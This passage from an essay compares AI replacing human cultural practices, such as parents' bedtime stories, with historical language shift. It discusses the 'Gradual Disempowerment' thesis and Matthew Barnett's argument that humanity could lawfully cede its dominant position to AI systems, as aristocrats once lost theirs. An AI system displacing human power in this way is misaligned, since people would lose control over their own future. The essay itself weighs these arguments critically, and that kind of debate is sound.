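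The AI case looks worst when we compare where the replacement culture comes from. The Dahalo father's sons could talk to tens of millions of people in Swahili. They could marry Swahili speakers, make friends with them and add their own jokes to the language. Leo's stories come from a system trained on human writing, so they contain a good deal of human culture, but they don't bring him into a new community. If AI replaces only some of his stories, he has plenty of other company. If it also replaces most of the people who would have taught him, advised him and made him laugh, the history of language shift is not a good guide to his life.

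An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that we should worry about handing high-stakes decisions to the wrong kind of AI, rather than about handing them over at all. This is reasonable when only the decision matters, since few patients care who worked out the right dose. It is less convincing for bedtime stories and love letters, which people value partly because of who they come from. The Point's editors ask what would remain of romantic love if nobody could explain why people should write their own love letters.

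Third-generation Latinos often notice their lack of Spanish because they meet people who speak it. To notice what AI has changed, people would similarly need to know others who do without it. The Point's editors describe some who already do, such as students at American colleges with rules against AI and adults who join technology-free reading groups in the Catskill Mountains. These groups are tiny compared with the Spanish-speaking world, and people join them for a limited time, as they would a retreat.

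Some readers of an essay on the death of English in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge suggested that smaller languages might escape the influence of AI. One joked that his native Dutch must be safer, and another imagined Taushiro becoming a home for creative and subversive work. Dutch is a more serious possibility than Taushiro, which had one speaker left, but chatbots already write Dutch fluently, so it may not escape for long.

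Earlier language shifts rarely threatened everyone at once. When the Mukogodo were giving up Yaaku for Maasai, the change did not affect Galician. Today people in Kenya and Spain can ask the same chatbot for a story. However, a commenter on the Xhosa essay expected AI to fragment culture further, as the internet has done, because people will generate their own entertainment, as he already often did. Everyone could then have different material, but it might still be alike, as the answers of Wenger and Kenett's 22 chatbots were. Nobody has yet measured whether the fragmenting or the homogenizing effect is stronger across a whole population.

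Language shift usually takes generations, while ChatGPT is less than four years old. Kulveit and colleagues are right that this speed leaves institutions little time, since a school system can take a decade to change what it teaches. But it also makes the change easier to notice. In a slow shift, each generation thinks its own situation is normal, and even the speakers often notice the loss too late, whereas nearly every adult now alive remembers life before chatbots and can say what has changed. Someone who was 15 when ChatGPT appeared will be 85 in 2092. If no one learns to write without AI any more, the remaining people who did will by then be in much the same position as the last speakers of a language.

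### Whether the precedent supports calm

The history of language shift can also support the opposite conclusion. Most people's ancestors gave up a language at some time, and most of the descendants have lived ordinary lives without regretting it. One commenter similarly objected that the Xhosa are a strange warning of extinction, since they now number more than nine million and are the second-largest ethnic group in South Africa. The essay's point, however, was that the belief died out, not the people. Cultures change all the time, and someone who treated every past change as a disaster would usually have been wrong.

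This is a good reason not to panic about people writing more alike. It is a weaker reason for calm about the larger changes that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because descendants did well partly thanks to other people. Bogon's grandchildren joined a community whose members could use their work, marry them and bring up children alongside theirs. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He fears that people will stop being needed. He also expects the early stages to feel good to the average person, as goods and services become cheaper and better. If he is right, people's happiness with AI today is weak evidence of how things will turn out.

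Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI progress, raised a broader objection in a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He wrote that groups have often lost relative power as economies grew, as the aristocracy did in the Industrial Revolution, and that people generally don't consider that a bad thing. Wealth was growing, so individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He thinks humans could similarly lose their dominant position to AI systems peacefully and lawfully and still live well.

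Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but as far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while their society became much richer.

People approve of the aristocracy's decline mainly because the winners were other humans, far more numerous and mostly poorer. If AI systems take over from humanity as a whole, all of us are in the aristocrats' position, and there may be no humans in the commoners' position to benefit. Barnett answers that the AI systems may have interests that count, as our children's do when they take over from us. That could be true, but his case then depends on AI systems having such interests, and we can't learn whether they do from the history of the aristocracy. Without that assumption, the comparison supports a transition only as far as humans share in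 the gains.

The aristocracy is an even worse model for the loss of a language or a custom. Lords lived on rents and dues that other people paid, so their loss was often somebody else's gain. But Bogon didn't make anyone poorer by speaking Kasabe, and Leo's inability to tell a story won't benefit anyone. Leo's family gains Clara's free evening and some very good stories, but they could mostly have had these without giving up the old habit altogether, just as the Dahalo father's sons could in principle have learned both languages.

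None of this makes it wrong for Clara to use the machine. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* offers a sensible way to separate harmless switching from the troubling kind. For Hakka, it recommends counting only the extra switching that unequal technology causes among people who would rather have kept using their own language. The equivalent for bedtime stories would be the evenings when Clara wanted to tell the story herself but couldn't compete with the machine for Leo's attention.

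That test works only for people who know both ways of doing things. Clara can say which evenings she regrets, but Leo can't, because to him bedtime means the machine's stories. Researchers who want to use the test will have to ask Clara's generation, and they will get better answers if they ask before those parents forget how they used to do bedtime.
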